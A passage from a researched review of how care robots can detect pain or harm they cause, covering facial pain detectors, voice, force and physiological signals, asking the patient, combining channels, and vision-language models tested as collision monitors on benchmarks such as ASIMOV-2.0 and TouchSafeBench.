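Prkachin and Hammal report that PwCT had an AUROC of 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for those without. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random painful case above a random painless one, so these are good results. But AUROC doesn't depend on how rare pain is, whereas the F1 score does, because it combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. On single frames of people with dementia, the F1 score was 0.30 for PwCT and 0.74 for the second human coder. Over 20 seconds, the scores were 0.63 and 0.87.

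*SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have since tested PwCT on 65 healthy older adults and begun a trial in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan. Taati and colleagues also tested PwCT on computer-generated faces and found that its accuracy differs between groups of people.

The method depends on a good picture of the person's neutral face. In the published tests, the group chose reference frames that human coders had already scored as 0. For care homes, the group suggests that staff could photograph residents at rest when they are admitted. If a resident's face already shows pain that day, the picture will include some of the expression the detector is meant to measure, and later scores will be too low. Kunz and colleagues avoid the single photograph by having their program learn the neutral face over time, but someone in pain most of the day could distort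 that too.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, a review of 47 studies, Viderman, Kalikanov and colleagues (2026) report that detection accuracy was often above 85% to 90%. They also warn of small samples, few tests in real settings and overfitting, where a system learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold for other people. Recent results on people not included in the training data range from very good to hardly better than guessing.

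*Pain in 3D* (2025) lists earlier video models with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on the UNBC-McMaster shoulder videos, and its own method comes close to them using single frames. The task is easier than it may sound, because the detector only has to match a coder's judgment of whether PSPI is at least 1, and closed eyes alone would meet that threshold.

*CLIP-AUTT* (Osama, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 81.5% for heat pain on ten people from BioVid, using a method that adapts to each person during the test. One of the models in Viderman's review had reached 73.2% on BioVid when its developers tested it on each person in turn after training it on the others. In Osama's test, accuracy was 100% for two of the ten people but 50%, no better than chance, for another two. The six other methods compared also scored 50% on those two people. Perhaps their faces hardly responded to the heat, in which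 case better software would not help much.

*ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best video result on AI4Pain. Its system cuts the face into quarters before analysing it, and chose correctly between no pain, low pain and high pain in 56% of cases. Guessing among three equally common answers would give 33%. It scored only 45% on the 12 people in the validation group, so the result may depend a good deal on which 12 people are in the test.

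Hospital patients provide a more realistic test. In *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026) filmed 50 fully conscious adults in a recovery room in Iran during their first half hour after surgery. The program's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the patients' own ratings, and it put 78.5% of readings in the correct category out of four. It correctly identified 85% of the readings with no pain but only 44% of those with severe pain, and placed the other severe readings in milder categories. The study excluded patients who needed an extra dose of opioids, which probably removed some of those in the worst pain.

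Some of the program's design choices could contribute to such errors. It uses the first few seconds of filming as the baseline for each patient's normal face, but someone who has just had surgery may already be grimacing. It also multiplies the pain score by 1.3 if the face looks angry and by 0.7 if it looks happy. A patient who smiles politely despite the pain would therefore get a lower score.

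The weakest results come from Bi and colleagues, who used a phone to film 36 people with chronic pain at a clinic, before and after injections. Their best system picked the correct one of five pain levels about 25% of the time, even after the group had removed eight recordings in which PSPI and the patient's rating disagreed badly. Always picking the most common level would do about as well, since a quarter of the videos belonged to that level.

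### Why the figures fall

A detector can do worse on whole episodes of pain than on single frames. Rezaei and colleagues mention an early system for the shoulder videos whose F1 score was 0.56 for single frames and 0.48 for whole sequences. It averaged its scores over each sequence, and a one-second grimace barely changes an average over 20 seconds. PwCT used the highest score instead, so a brief grimace still counted, and it did better over 20 seconds than on single frames. But with this method, one badly misread frame can cause a false alarm.

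The 20-second figures are also a poor measure of timing. If the woman winces at second 3 and the detector responds to something else at second 18, the two highest scores may still match and be counted as agreement. That 15-second gap may not matter to a nurse who checks a pain chart every hour, but the one-second figures are more relevant for a robot whose arm is pressing on a shoulder. For people with dementia, the one-second correlation is 0.57, compared with 0.82 over 20 seconds.

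Accuracy falls again when a detector is tested on people who were not in its training data. *Automated detection of pain levels using deep feature extraction* describes two studies of pain in newborn babies by Brahnam and colleagues. When pictures of the same 26 babies appeared in both training and testing, the system was 100% accurate. The other study tested a different classifier on babies it had not been trained on, and accuracy was 90.2%. A network trained on pictures of a baby can use the shape of that baby's face to recall the right answer without learning much about pain, but this would not help a robot in a new ward.

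Some researchers also change the mix of cases in the test. A well-known network had a published correlation of 0.78 on the shoulder videos, but Rezaei and colleagues got only 0.48 when they rebuilt it. They think this is because the original researchers had evened out the numbers of painful and painless frames, while Rezaei's team kept pain as rare as it was in the recordings.

Facial expressions of clinical pain differ from those produced by laboratory heat. In a typical heat experiment, such as the one that supplied Lautenbacher and colleagues with their videos, healthy volunteers sit still, look at a screen and don't talk. Even then, Lautenbacher's group left out 44 of 126 people because their faces did not respond consistently to the heat. At Bi's clinic, patients talked, and talking activated AU4 and AU7 so strongly that some people with little pain had high PSPI scores. Others reported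 severe pain with an almost neutral face. A recording's average PSPI was almost uncorrelated with the patient's pain rating (−0.07). A model that had worked on BioVid performed near chance on these patients, even after its final stage was retrained.

A robot that turns someone in bed has an easier task than Bi's camera in one respect, because it needs to detect sudden pain caused by movement, not chronic pain. Results from the shoulder and Regina videos are therefore a better guide to its accuracy than results from the chronic pain clinic. But the patient may well talk while the robot moves them, and a detector that mistakes talking for pain would keep interrupting the movement.

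Most systems have also learned only to distinguish pain from no pain. Kunz and colleagues point out that developers rarely include faces showing anger, disgust or fear in their data, so nobody knows how such systems respond to them. A robot should probably stop for terror as well as pain, but these results don't show that a pain detector would recognise terror.

### When the camera loses the face

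These accuracy figures apply only to faces that the software could analyze. In the Regina videos, Rezaei and colleagues discarded 35% of the frames because the program found no face or the person had turned too far from the camera. Three cameras filmed each session, from above and from both sides. When a head turns, the software misplaces the eyes and mouth, and straightening the picture then distorts the whole face. Fitting a three-dimensional model to the face did not solve the problem.

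The lost frames limit even a good detector. If it can read 65% of frames, recognises pain in 90% of the painful frames it can read, and pain is equally common in the frames it loses, then it recognises about 59% of all painful frames (0.65 × 90%). A wince that lasts several seconds may still be visible in some readable frames. But people turn their heads when someone moves them, which is also when a bad shoulder hurts most, so pain may be more common in the lost frames.

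The robot can also block its own view. To turn the woman, it reaches across her chest, and a camera on its head may show mostly its forearm. None of these studies tested a face hidden in this way, and Lautenbacher and colleagues excluded 17 volunteers because glasses or hair covered part of the face. The AI4Pain results are somewhat encouraging, since Gkikas and colleagues' system scored 55.7% using only the lower left quarter of the face, almost as much as with all four quarters. But they had trained it on that quarter, which stayed in view throughout, whereas the robot's arm covers different parts of the face as it moves.

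Lighting seems to be a smaller problem as long as the program can find the face. Rezaei and colleagues evened out the contrast in every frame, and skipping this step lowered the correlations by no more than 0.03. But they had already discarded frames too dark for the program to find a face, and a robot that helps people to the toilet at night will record many such frames.

More cameras would help, such as one above the bed and one on each side, because the robot's arm couldn't block them all at once. The software also has to treat a hidden face as missing information. Tarkhan and colleagues' program ignores facial points it can't use and falls back on a "neutral" emotion when its emotion reader fails. This keeps the display running in a recovery room with staff nearby, but on a robot it could produce a report that the woman is fine when the camera is blocked.

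## Voice, movement, body signals and asking the person

When the robot's forearm hides the woman's face, the robot can still listen to her, feel her stiffen against its arm, and ask her how she is. If she wears sensors, it can also measure her sweat and pulse. Some of these signals arrive sooner than others. They also fail for different reasons, so one may still work when another doesn't.

Nurses already look beyond the face for signs of pain. Smrke, Milošič and colleagues (2025), in *Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, reviewed 34 studies. Facial expressions were a sign of pain in 59% of them and body movements in 44%. But in 85% of the studies only human observers judged the signs, so most of this evidence is about what people, rather than robots, can notice.

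### Cries, groans and "stop"

A microphone can pick up a person's voice in the dark or when the person is out of view. Software usually analyses a voice by cutting the sound into very short pieces and measuring each one. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) took a 20-millisecond piece every 10 milliseconds and extracted 25 features, including loudness, pitch and small irregularities in the voice. Their classifier then processed three seconds at a time. A program that detects only the word "stop" can react faster, within about a second of hearing it.

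People in pain may say "ow", "no" or "my arm!" instead of using the word "pain". In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) let people use any wording. Their robot sent a transcript to the language model GPT-4, which classified each remark as a request, a complaint, a reaction to a possible mistake or irrelevant. This flexibility depends on a remote service, and they had to exclude some trials because that service went down or other equipment broke. A care robot would need a simple recogniser for "stop" that runs on the robot itself.

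A television, an oxygen mask or the robot's own motors can drown out a groan, and a groan that the robot does detect may come from the next bed. Speech recognition also works less well for people whose illness affects their speech. A more basic problem is that people alone with a robot say little. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. Groups spoke about 69 sentences per visit, but people on their own spoke about 3. Wordless sounds other than laughter accompanied 42% of the robot's errors, but they also occurred in 28% of visits at times when nothing was going wrong. A sharp pain would probably draw more cries than a spoiled coffee.

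### Flinching, guarding and resistance

People in pain also flinch, pull away, or tense their muscles to protect the sore part, which clinicians call guarding. A camera can detect this with software that estimates the position of each joint from frame to frame. However, a blanket hides the joints, and because the robot is also moving the person's body, the software has to separate the person's own movements from those the robot causes.

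The robot's force sensors avoid the first problem and help with the second. The robot can estimate how much force it needs to move a relaxed limb, and compare this with what it measures:

unexplained resistance = measured force − predicted force

The same works for torque. When the robot raised the woman's arm to dress her, it applied 18 newton-metres at the shoulder. The arm's weight accounted for only 8, so the robot could register the other 10 as unexplained. A stiff joint resists whether or not it hurts, so this doesn't prove she is in pain. A sudden rise in torque at an angle where the arm moved easily a minute earlier would be stronger evidence. Robots commonly read such sensors hundreds of times a second, so most of the delay in detecting resistance comes from the person's muscles.

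*Impedance Sliding-Mode Control Based on Stiffness Scheduling for Rehabilitation Robot Systems* presents contact-force curves that show when a participant's arm was shaking and when the muscles were too tense for the participant to follow the robot. The experiment did not test whether pain caused the shaking or tension.

In *Pain State Classification of Stiff Knee Joint Using Electromyogram*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2025) studied pain while a robot bent patients' knees, which were stiff after a fracture. The treatment bends the knee until it hurts moderately, at 3 on a scale of 0 to 10, so the robot has to find that point rather than avoid pain altogether. The group put electrodes over four thigh muscles and used a classifier to judge the electrical activity in quarter-second windows.

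The robot bent the knees of seven patients eight times each. One classifier flagged pain before the knee reached the patient's limit in 53 of the 56 bends, with an average error of 6.5 degrees. Another did so in 52 bends, with an average error of 4.5 degrees. These are some of the most encouraging results in the field for a robot, but the test was easy. The group trained the classifiers separately for each patient and ran them on recordings afterwards. During the bends, the robot stopped at an angle the experimenter had found by bending the knee slowly and asking the patient.

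Another problem is that all the samples labelled "painful" came from the seconds when the robot held the knee at its limit, so the classifier may have learned to recognise a bent knee as well as a painful one. The group tested four healthy people and found much smaller changes in muscle activity, with no consistent pattern, which suggests that bending alone does not explain the result.

Few care home residents will want electrodes on their thighs every morning. Zheng and colleagues report that, in preliminary tests, the load on the robot's motor also reflected pain, and a robot could measure this load without attaching anything to the patient. But the load is a poor guide to pain in patients who are too weak to resist the robot. Muscle spasms, the rigidity of Parkinson's disease and a patient's attempts to help can also cause resistance without pain.

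### Skin conductance, pulse and brain signals

Pain activates the sympathetic nerves, which make the palms sweat. Sweat helps the skin conduct electricity, so two electrodes on the fingers can measure the response. According to *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables*, the response typically begins 1 to 5 seconds after the stimulus. A robot arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel 10 to 50 cm in that time. Skin conductance may help a robot notice that a patient transfer is going badly, but it responds too slowly for the robot to stop a sudden press in time.

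Heart signals have a timing problem too, because the usual measures of heart rate variability need about a minute of data. In *A Multimodal Autonomic Sensing Framework for Objective Assessment of Patient Responses*, Kong, Choi and colleagues (2026) instead gave a neural network the intervals between individual heartbeats, together with skin conductance and the activity of nerves in the skin. They tested it on 49 dental patients while a dentist held a very cold pellet against their teeth. The network detected a response with 75% sensitivity and 85% specificity, but "response" included a mild feeling of cold as well as pain. Its balanced accuracy in distinguishing between no response, a mild one and an intense one was 60%, where guessing would give 33%.

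Skin conductance contributed most to these results. The researchers excluded patients whose medicines had anticholinergic side effects, because such drugs can affect skin conductance. Many older people take these drugs, for bladder problems and other conditions, so skin conductance may be a poor signal for them.

Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling*, used ten-second recordings from wearable sensors in the AI4Pain experiments with electrical stimulation. They report an F1 score of 0.815 for detecting pain. Two thirds of the recordings were painful, so a program that always answered "pain" would score 0.80. Their results imply a sensitivity of about 76% and a specificity of about 78%. On a ward where 20 of 1,000 transfers are painful, a detector with those figures would catch 15 of them and cause about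 218 false stops.

The system also did little better than guessing when it had to tell arm pain from hand pain, because the nerves that control sweating and heart rate respond in much the same way to both. So even if these signals show that the woman is in pain, they can't show that it comes from the shoulder the robot is pressing.

In *A Lightweight Transformer for Pain Recognition from Brain Activity*, Gkikas, Arzate Cruz and colleagues (2026) used sensors on the head that shine near-infrared light into the brain to track blood oxygen. Their system distinguished no, low and high pain with 50% accuracy on the AI4Pain test group. The paper also lists a video system that reached 55.0% and a system combining video with brain signals that reached 55.7%. These were different systems, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to put sensors on a patient's head if a camera can see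 the face.

All the signals in this group are limited because they respond to arousal in general. *A systematic review of neurophysiological sensing for the assessment of acute pain* found that stress was the most commonly reported confounding factor. *Psychophysiological research in real-world environments* reports that skin conductance does not distinguish well between pleasant and unpleasant arousal, and that temperature and physical activity also affect it. Sitting up in bed is physical activity for a frail person. If the woman's pulse rises as the robot helps her up, she may be in pain, afraid, exerting herself or pleased to be getting up.

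Even so, strong emotion doesn't necessarily hide pain. Silva and Sebastião (2023), in *Using the Electrocardiogram for Pain Classification under Emotional Contexts*, trained models on heart signals recorded in either a neutral or a fearful setting and tested them on signals from the other. Balanced accuracy reached 97.7%, so the response to pain seems to have been similar in both. They also ran a separate test on new people, which is harder, and the 97.7% does not come from that test. A signal that responds to both pain and terror is partly an advantage for a robot that should stop for either, but the robot will also stop for effort and excitement.

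### Learning from reactions to mistakes

Some roboticists use people's reactions to detect when a robot has made an error. If someone gasps as the gripper closes, something has probably gone wrong, even if the robot's own checks found no problem. The ERR@HRI series of public competitions tests this idea.

For the 2025 competition, Cao and colleagues supplied measurements of the faces, head movements and speech of 42 people talking to a robot or a voice assistant. They did not release the recordings, to protect privacy. The organisers' baseline program detected 40% of the robots' errors in 20 test sessions and raised 163 false alarms, or about one every 70 seconds if those sessions were of average length. Two teams did better than the baseline. But people did not react to every error, so a program that relies on their reactions cannot detect all of them.

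The 2026 competition used webcam videos of people watching robots and humans fail at tasks. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the baseline had a balanced accuracy of 50.4% at telling from a viewer's face whether the clip showed a failure, about the same as guessing. All three teams beat the baseline in at least one part of the competition. None of the ERR@HRI competitions so far has involved a robot touching anyone, so the scores are only a loose guide to how well a robot could detect that it is hurting someone.

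Stiber, Taylor and Huang built the idea into a working robot arm and tested it with 28 people, half of whom used a version that responded only to spoken reports. The full version monitored the person's face over a sliding four-second window. If more than half of the window looked like a reaction to an error, and the robot had moved in the past three seconds, the robot paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?"

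When people built a bench with this robot, it detected errors from their reactions after an average of 7.7 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds from spoken reports. In a packing task, detection took 5.4 seconds from reactions and 4.0 seconds from spoken reports, but the difference was not statistically significant. The robot detected every error that its users noticed. The three-second check is also a crude test of whether the robot caused a reaction. A care robot needs to test for cause to distinguish pain it causes from pain that was already there.

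If the person answered that nothing was wrong, the program became less sensitive to facial reactions for a while. This reduces false alarms when someone is packing boxes, but it would be risky in care. If the woman in the bed said "I'm fine" out of politeness, the robot would be less likely to notice her next wince.

Reactions were slower and harder to interpret at the coffee robot. People reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, but they took 19 seconds on average to react, and some were looking at their phones. They smiled during 60% of errors, and in 62% of visits they also smiled at other times. Grimacing and freezing were much clearer signs of an error, since the researchers saw them only during errors. But people grimaced at 21% of errors and froze at 14%, so a robot that relied on those two signs would have missed most errors.

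Published tests of distress detectors on robots that feed, dress or massage people are hard to find. *WAFFLE* (2025) uses sensors worn by the person being fed to decide when the robot should offer the next bite. One user said the sensors let them carry on a conversation without having to signal. This suggests that people may accept wearable sensors during physical help, but it doesn't show whether the sensors could detect choking, fear or pain.

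### Asking

Asking can prevent pain as well as shorten it, whereas most of the methods so far can only shorten pain that has already begun. If the robot asks the woman which shoulder is sore before it touches her, it can learn about a joint that became inflamed overnight and hold her on the other side. The experimenter set the stopping angle for Zheng and colleagues' robot by asking this kind of question. In *Design, control, and computational validation of a mechanically decoupled 3-DOF ankle rehabilitation*, a therapist asks the patient and enters a low, medium or high pain level. The device then cuts its range of movement to about 65% for medium and 33% for high. The therapist can change the level only between sessions or during a pause, so the setting does not protect a patient whose ankle starts to hurt halfway through a movement.

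During a task, spoken questions work best at natural pauses, such as before the robot turns the woman and again before it sits her up. Between questions, she needs a faster way to stop the robot.

A robot can be designed to move only while the person holds down a button. If they let go, faint or drop the button, the robot stops, and no software has to interpret their behaviour. But people in pain may clench their hands and keep the button pressed. For this reason, industrial robots often have a three-position switch, which stops the robot when the operator releases the switch or squeezes it hard.

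With a squeeze bulb, like those hospitals give patients in MRI scanners, the person instead squeezes to raise the alarm. This suits someone who can't keep a button pressed for several minutes. But if she drops the bulb, she can no longer use it to stop the robot, and the robot may not detect that anything has changed.

A person can make an agreed gesture without holding any equipment. Kong and colleagues' dental patients raised a hand when they began to feel the cold. A robot holding someone's arm would need a different gesture, and its camera would have to detect that gesture. One user quoted in *WAFFLE* complained that the robot could not see their open mouth, which was the signal for food, and also found it awkward to open their mouth in the middle of a conversation.

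Another person can hold the emergency button instead. Some participants in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) wanted carers to be able to step in when needed. But watchers can hesitate, as Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues found when professional dancers worked with robot arms (*Somatic Safety*, 2025). Once, an arm replayed the wrong movement and approached a dancer who was leaning back on cushions. For about ten seconds, people in the room showed concern through glances, shifts in posture and a worried noise, but nobody spoke. Then the colleague with the button pressed it, and was afraid that she hadn't pressed it properly. In an earlier dance, a button-holder watched uneasily as an arm touched a dancer's back, but didn't press the button because the dancer seemed to be taking the risk on purpose.

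Asking a person about their pain is better than inferring it when they are awake, understand the question and can answer in time. It is also the only way to find out whether the pain is acceptable to them. Two patients may grimace equally during a knee exercise when one wants to continue and the other wants to stop, and measuring their faces or muscles would not show which is which.

Asking the person fails for people who are asleep, sedated, delirious or in the late stages of dementia, and it is too slow for a sudden jolt. Some people who could answer prefer not to complain. One participant in Stiber, Taylor and Huang's study felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong, and was relieved when it noticed by itself. The form of the question also matters, because a robot that waits for a "yes" before each stage will stay still if nobody answers, while one that carries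 on until it hears "no" will keep moving someone who cannot speak.

### Combining channels

The simplest way to combine signals is to stop when any one of them crosses a threshold. Kong and colleagues describe a dental system from 2005 that monitored a muscle under the jaw, the movement of a finger and the patient's voice, and cut off the electrical stimulus as soon as any of the three responded.

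Newer systems usually train one model on all the signals together, but the gains can be small. Kyprakis and colleagues' main model classified signals as no pain, arm pain or hand pain. Its F1 score was 0.472 with skin conductance alone, 0.437 with pulse alone and 0.512 with both. The same nerves drive sweating and the pulse, so the two signals carry some of the same information. Adding breathing lowered the score to 0.497, perhaps because ten seconds is too short to show a change in breathing.

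Shared causes matter most when they make both channels miss the same person. Suppose that a face camera and a microphone each detect 70% of painful transfers. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them, and the pair would detect 91%. But suppose also that a fifth of painful transfers involve people who neither grimace nor cry out much, because of habit, sedation or Parkinson's disease. Each channel detects 10% of the pain in this quiet group and 85% in everyone else, which still averages 70%. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the totals for 1,000 painful transfers look like this:

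| | Painful transfers | Camera misses | Microphone misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patients | 200 | 180 | 180 | 162 |
| Other patients | 800 | 120 | 120 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 180 |

The pair misses 180 painful transfers, twice as many as the simple multiplication predicted, and detects 82% instead of 91%. Quiet patients account for 162 of the 180. In general, if the channels miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of painful events, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

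share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

In this example ρ is about 0.43, and the second term adds another 9%.

A less accurate third channel can therefore be the better choice if it works equally well on quiet patients. Another channel with the same weakness, detecting 85% of the pain in most patients and 10% in quiet ones, would reduce the 180 misses only to about 149. A force sensor that detected just 60% of painful transfers in both groups would reduce them to 72. This assumes that quiet patients still tense their muscles, which is plausible for someone who hides pain out of habit but not for someone under heavy sedation. Heavy sedation could make all three channels fail at once. Channels can also fail together because of a fault in the robot, such as a crash in a computer they share.

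Extra channels also bring extra false stops. Suppose the camera and the microphone each have 95% specificity and their false alarms are independent. On the ward where 20 of 1,000 transfers are painful, the camera alone would catch 14 of them and cause 49 false stops. Stopping when either channel indicates pain would catch about 16 and cause about 96 false stops. Stopping only when both indicate pain would cause only 2 or 3 false stops but catch just 12 painful transfers.

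## Using general vision-language models to notice harm

A vision-language model is a general AI model that takes images or video with text and answers in text. Every second or so, the robot can send it a few camera frames with a question in ordinary words, such as "Is the robot hurting this person, or about to?" A simple program stops the motors if the answer is yes. This takes much less preparation than using a face camera, a microphone or a torque sensor, each of which picks up one kind of sign that its designers have to define beforehand.

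A general vision-language model might notice that a robot's elbow is about to knock hot tea onto a woman's blanket, even if nobody has trained it on spilled tea. It would have to recognise that hot tea is dangerous and work out where the elbow is. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that models were much better at recognising danger in a written description than at seeing what a robot's body is touching.

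### Danger in words and on video

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models understand physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. The researchers used an AI model to turn written reports of injuries treated at about 100 US emergency departments into short scenarios, each with an action a robot or assistant might take next. Five people then answered safety questions about each scenario, and the researchers dropped those on which the five disagreed too much. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother.

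In September 2025, the best models on the 319 text scenarios were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. On average, they picked the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time and correctly judged whether it would be severe 88.7% of the time. Models were less accurate at predicting the effects of actions, with top scores of 74% for how an action would change the risk and 66% for how severe the injury would be afterwards. A robot needs to predict these effects too, because any action it takes, including stopping, can be the wrong one.

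The group also used Veo 3, a video generator, to make 287 clips of 5 to 10 seconds. Someone faces a realistic risk of injury in 94 of them, and the others include situations that only look dangerous. All the model families were less accurate on video than on text. The gap was 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini may have had an advantage because the group used it to help generate the benchmark.

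For the clips with an injury, the models also had to name the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and came within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of clips. This is a good result, given that the raters' own answers could vary by nearly as much. But the 56% counts answers up to half a second late as successes, even though the robot could no longer have prevented the injury by then. The models also saw the whole clip before answering, whereas a robot has to decide before it knows how the scene ends.

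A third part of ASIMOV-2.0 covers the robot's own limits. The models received 164 pictures, each with a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and had to point to objects that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of responses broke the rule. After training on just 200 further examples, one of Google DeepMind's robotics models broke the rule less often than all the others, so some of this weakness is probably easy to fix.

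### Seeing what the robot touches

In most of ASIMOV-2.0, the danger comes from pills, sockets or falls, and no robot is touching anyone. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, May 2026) introduces TouchSafeBench, which covers a much narrower set of dangers but tests whether a model can tell that a robot has hit someone. The benchmark uses a simulator of furnished homes, where a four-legged robot with an arm either follows a walking human figure or moves objects around in the same room. It has 2,940 episodes, one for each combination of 49 homes, 2 tasks, 10 random starts and 3 human figures. The simulator records every contact, so the right answers don't depend on anyone's judgement.

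Each model receives three moments from an episode. In the first task, it classifies the robot as operating safely, colliding with the furniture or walls, or colliding with the person. In the second, it predicts which kind of collision, if either, is about to happen. Each task has 450 clips, 150 for each answer.

Wang and colleagues score the models mainly by Macro-F1. For each possible answer they calculate

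F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Precision is the share of a model's answers for a given label, such as "person collision", that are right. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so labelling most safe clips correctly can't make up for missing one kind of collision. GPT-5.5's best macro-F1 was 56%, the average of 53% for safe clips, 43% for collisions with furniture and walls, and 73% for collisions with people. Random guessing would give about 33%.

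The table shows the models' May 2026 results on ordinary colour images from four cameras: one on the robot's arm, one on the person's head, and two filming from outside. One human expert labelled a third of the clips under the same conditions. A near miss is a clip in which the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the person but doesn't touch anything during the period the warning covers.

| | Collision now (Macro-F1) | Collision coming (Macro-F1) | False alarms on near misses |
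|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 48% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 49% | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46% | 41% | 34% |
| Human expert | 74% | 75% | 22% |

A robot with GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate would stop needlessly about 37 times a day if it passed close to people 50 times a day without touching them. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind trained specially for robotics, raised far fewer false alarms but was no better overall at recognising collisions.

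Missed collisions are more worrying. When the robot was already colliding with the person, the models gave the right answer for an average of only 39% of clips, ranging from 15% to 63% across the conditions tested. Some of the wrong answers may have been "furniture or walls", which would also stop a robot, so the share of collisions that raised no alarm could be lower than 61%. For collisions with furniture and walls, the models were right for an average of 21% of clips. These collisions matter to people too, because a robot that hits a bedside table can spill the tea on it.

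The models made different mistakes depending on the question. When asked to describe the present, they correctly called 79% of near misses safe but overlooked most collisions. When asked to predict the next second, they called only 44% of near misses safe. So a developer who changes "is the robot hitting her?" to "is the robot about to hit her?" may mostly be trading missed harms for false stops.

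Collisions are hard to recognise partly because neither the camera on the robot's arm nor the one on the person's head shows the whole robot, and a light touch leaves no visible trace. With only those two cameras, the expert's Macro-F1 for present collisions was 58%. The expert did better with outside cameras, but practice may explain some of the improvement because the two-camera clips came first. Outside cameras helped the models less. Depth images, which record the distance to every point in view, hardly helped. Adding them to GPT-5.5's two-camera colour images raised its score from 50.9% to 51.4%. A map of the room from above cut GPT-5.5's false alarms on near misses to 34%, but its score for recognising present collisions fell to 37%.

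### Accurate descriptions and wrong answers

In many of its wrong answers, the model described the scene sensibly. In one clip, the robot has run into a wall, which fills the view of its arm camera. The model described the wall correctly but inferred that the robot's body was some way behind the camera, and answered "safe". In other clips, it noted that a doorway was very close but ruled out a collision because it saw no overlap or bending, which those cameras could not have shown. It also wrongly reported danger because a person looked large in the picture, although the person was standing still outside the robot's path.

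A nurse who read these explanations might well trust the monitor, since they name the right objects and sound careful. But "the robot's forearm is supporting her left shoulder" could be accurate even if the forearm is pressing hard enough to hurt the woman in the bed badly. A camera does not measure force, so the monitor would produce the same sentence at 20 N and at 200 N.

To check whether the simulator had caused the poor results, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of people walking around a wheeled robot. Nobody touched the robot in these recordings, so the model had to say whether the robot was within a metre of the person wearing the camera. It was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it raised false alarms on 10 of 12 near misses. It was right 66% of the time when predicting whether the robot was about to come that close.

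The model also had to estimate the distances. In 49 of 50 clips, its answer about the present matched its own estimates. It reported danger when it had put the robot within a metre, and safety when it had not. But the correlation between those estimates and the measured distances was only 0.24. In 6 of 20 frames in which the robot was more than 2 metres away, the model put it within 1 metre. GPT-5.5 followed the rule almost perfectly but failed because it misjudged the distance, so training it to obey more strictly would have changed almost nothing.

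### Asking again, and waiting for the answer

A vision-language model can give different answers to the same question about the same pictures. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 three times on the same 120 clips from each task. Any two runs disagreed on about 11% of clips for current collisions and 10% for upcoming ones. Accuracy on current collisions was 45%, 48% and 43%. A robot that sent frames to the model every second could therefore get a "yes" and then a "no" even if nothing in the room had changed.

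Taking a majority vote across runs removes some of this flicker but doesn't make the monitor more accurate, because the model tends to make the same mistakes each time. The majority answer was right for 44% of the clips, about the same as a single run. The best of three reworded prompts raised accuracy by only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

Speed is a separate problem. In TouchSafeBench, the pictures that precede a collision with a person come from 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact, so a correct warning that took a second would arrive too late. The benchmark doesn't measure response time. The obvious ways to get faster answers make them less accurate. When GPT-5.5 had to answer with a single letter, without first writing out distances and movements, its accuracy on present collisions fell from 45% to 39%. Jindal and colleagues found that smaller models, which are fast enough to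 run on the robot itself, were generally less accurate than large ones. GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. Letting small models reason for longer narrowed the gap in the tests of the robot's own limits, but longer reasoning also takes time.

A vision-language model is better suited to hazards that build up over several seconds, such as a drip line tightening as a robot turns a patient. For a sudden press, a force sensor will almost always respond first.

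### Newer models

None of the models in these tests is the latest of its kind. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.5, most recently GPT-6.2 Astra, so the TouchSafeBench results from May 2026 may underestimate what newer models can do.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, the successor to ER 1.6, on 30 July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it does better than ER 1.6 and other leading models on a test of detecting people nearby. It also halted a humanoid robot when a person came close, and resumed work once the area was clear. On videos of tasks, it found the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That result may not carry over to physical contact with people, such as judging when to stop pressing on a shoulder. The company says the model is four times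 as fast as much larger models with similar accuracy.

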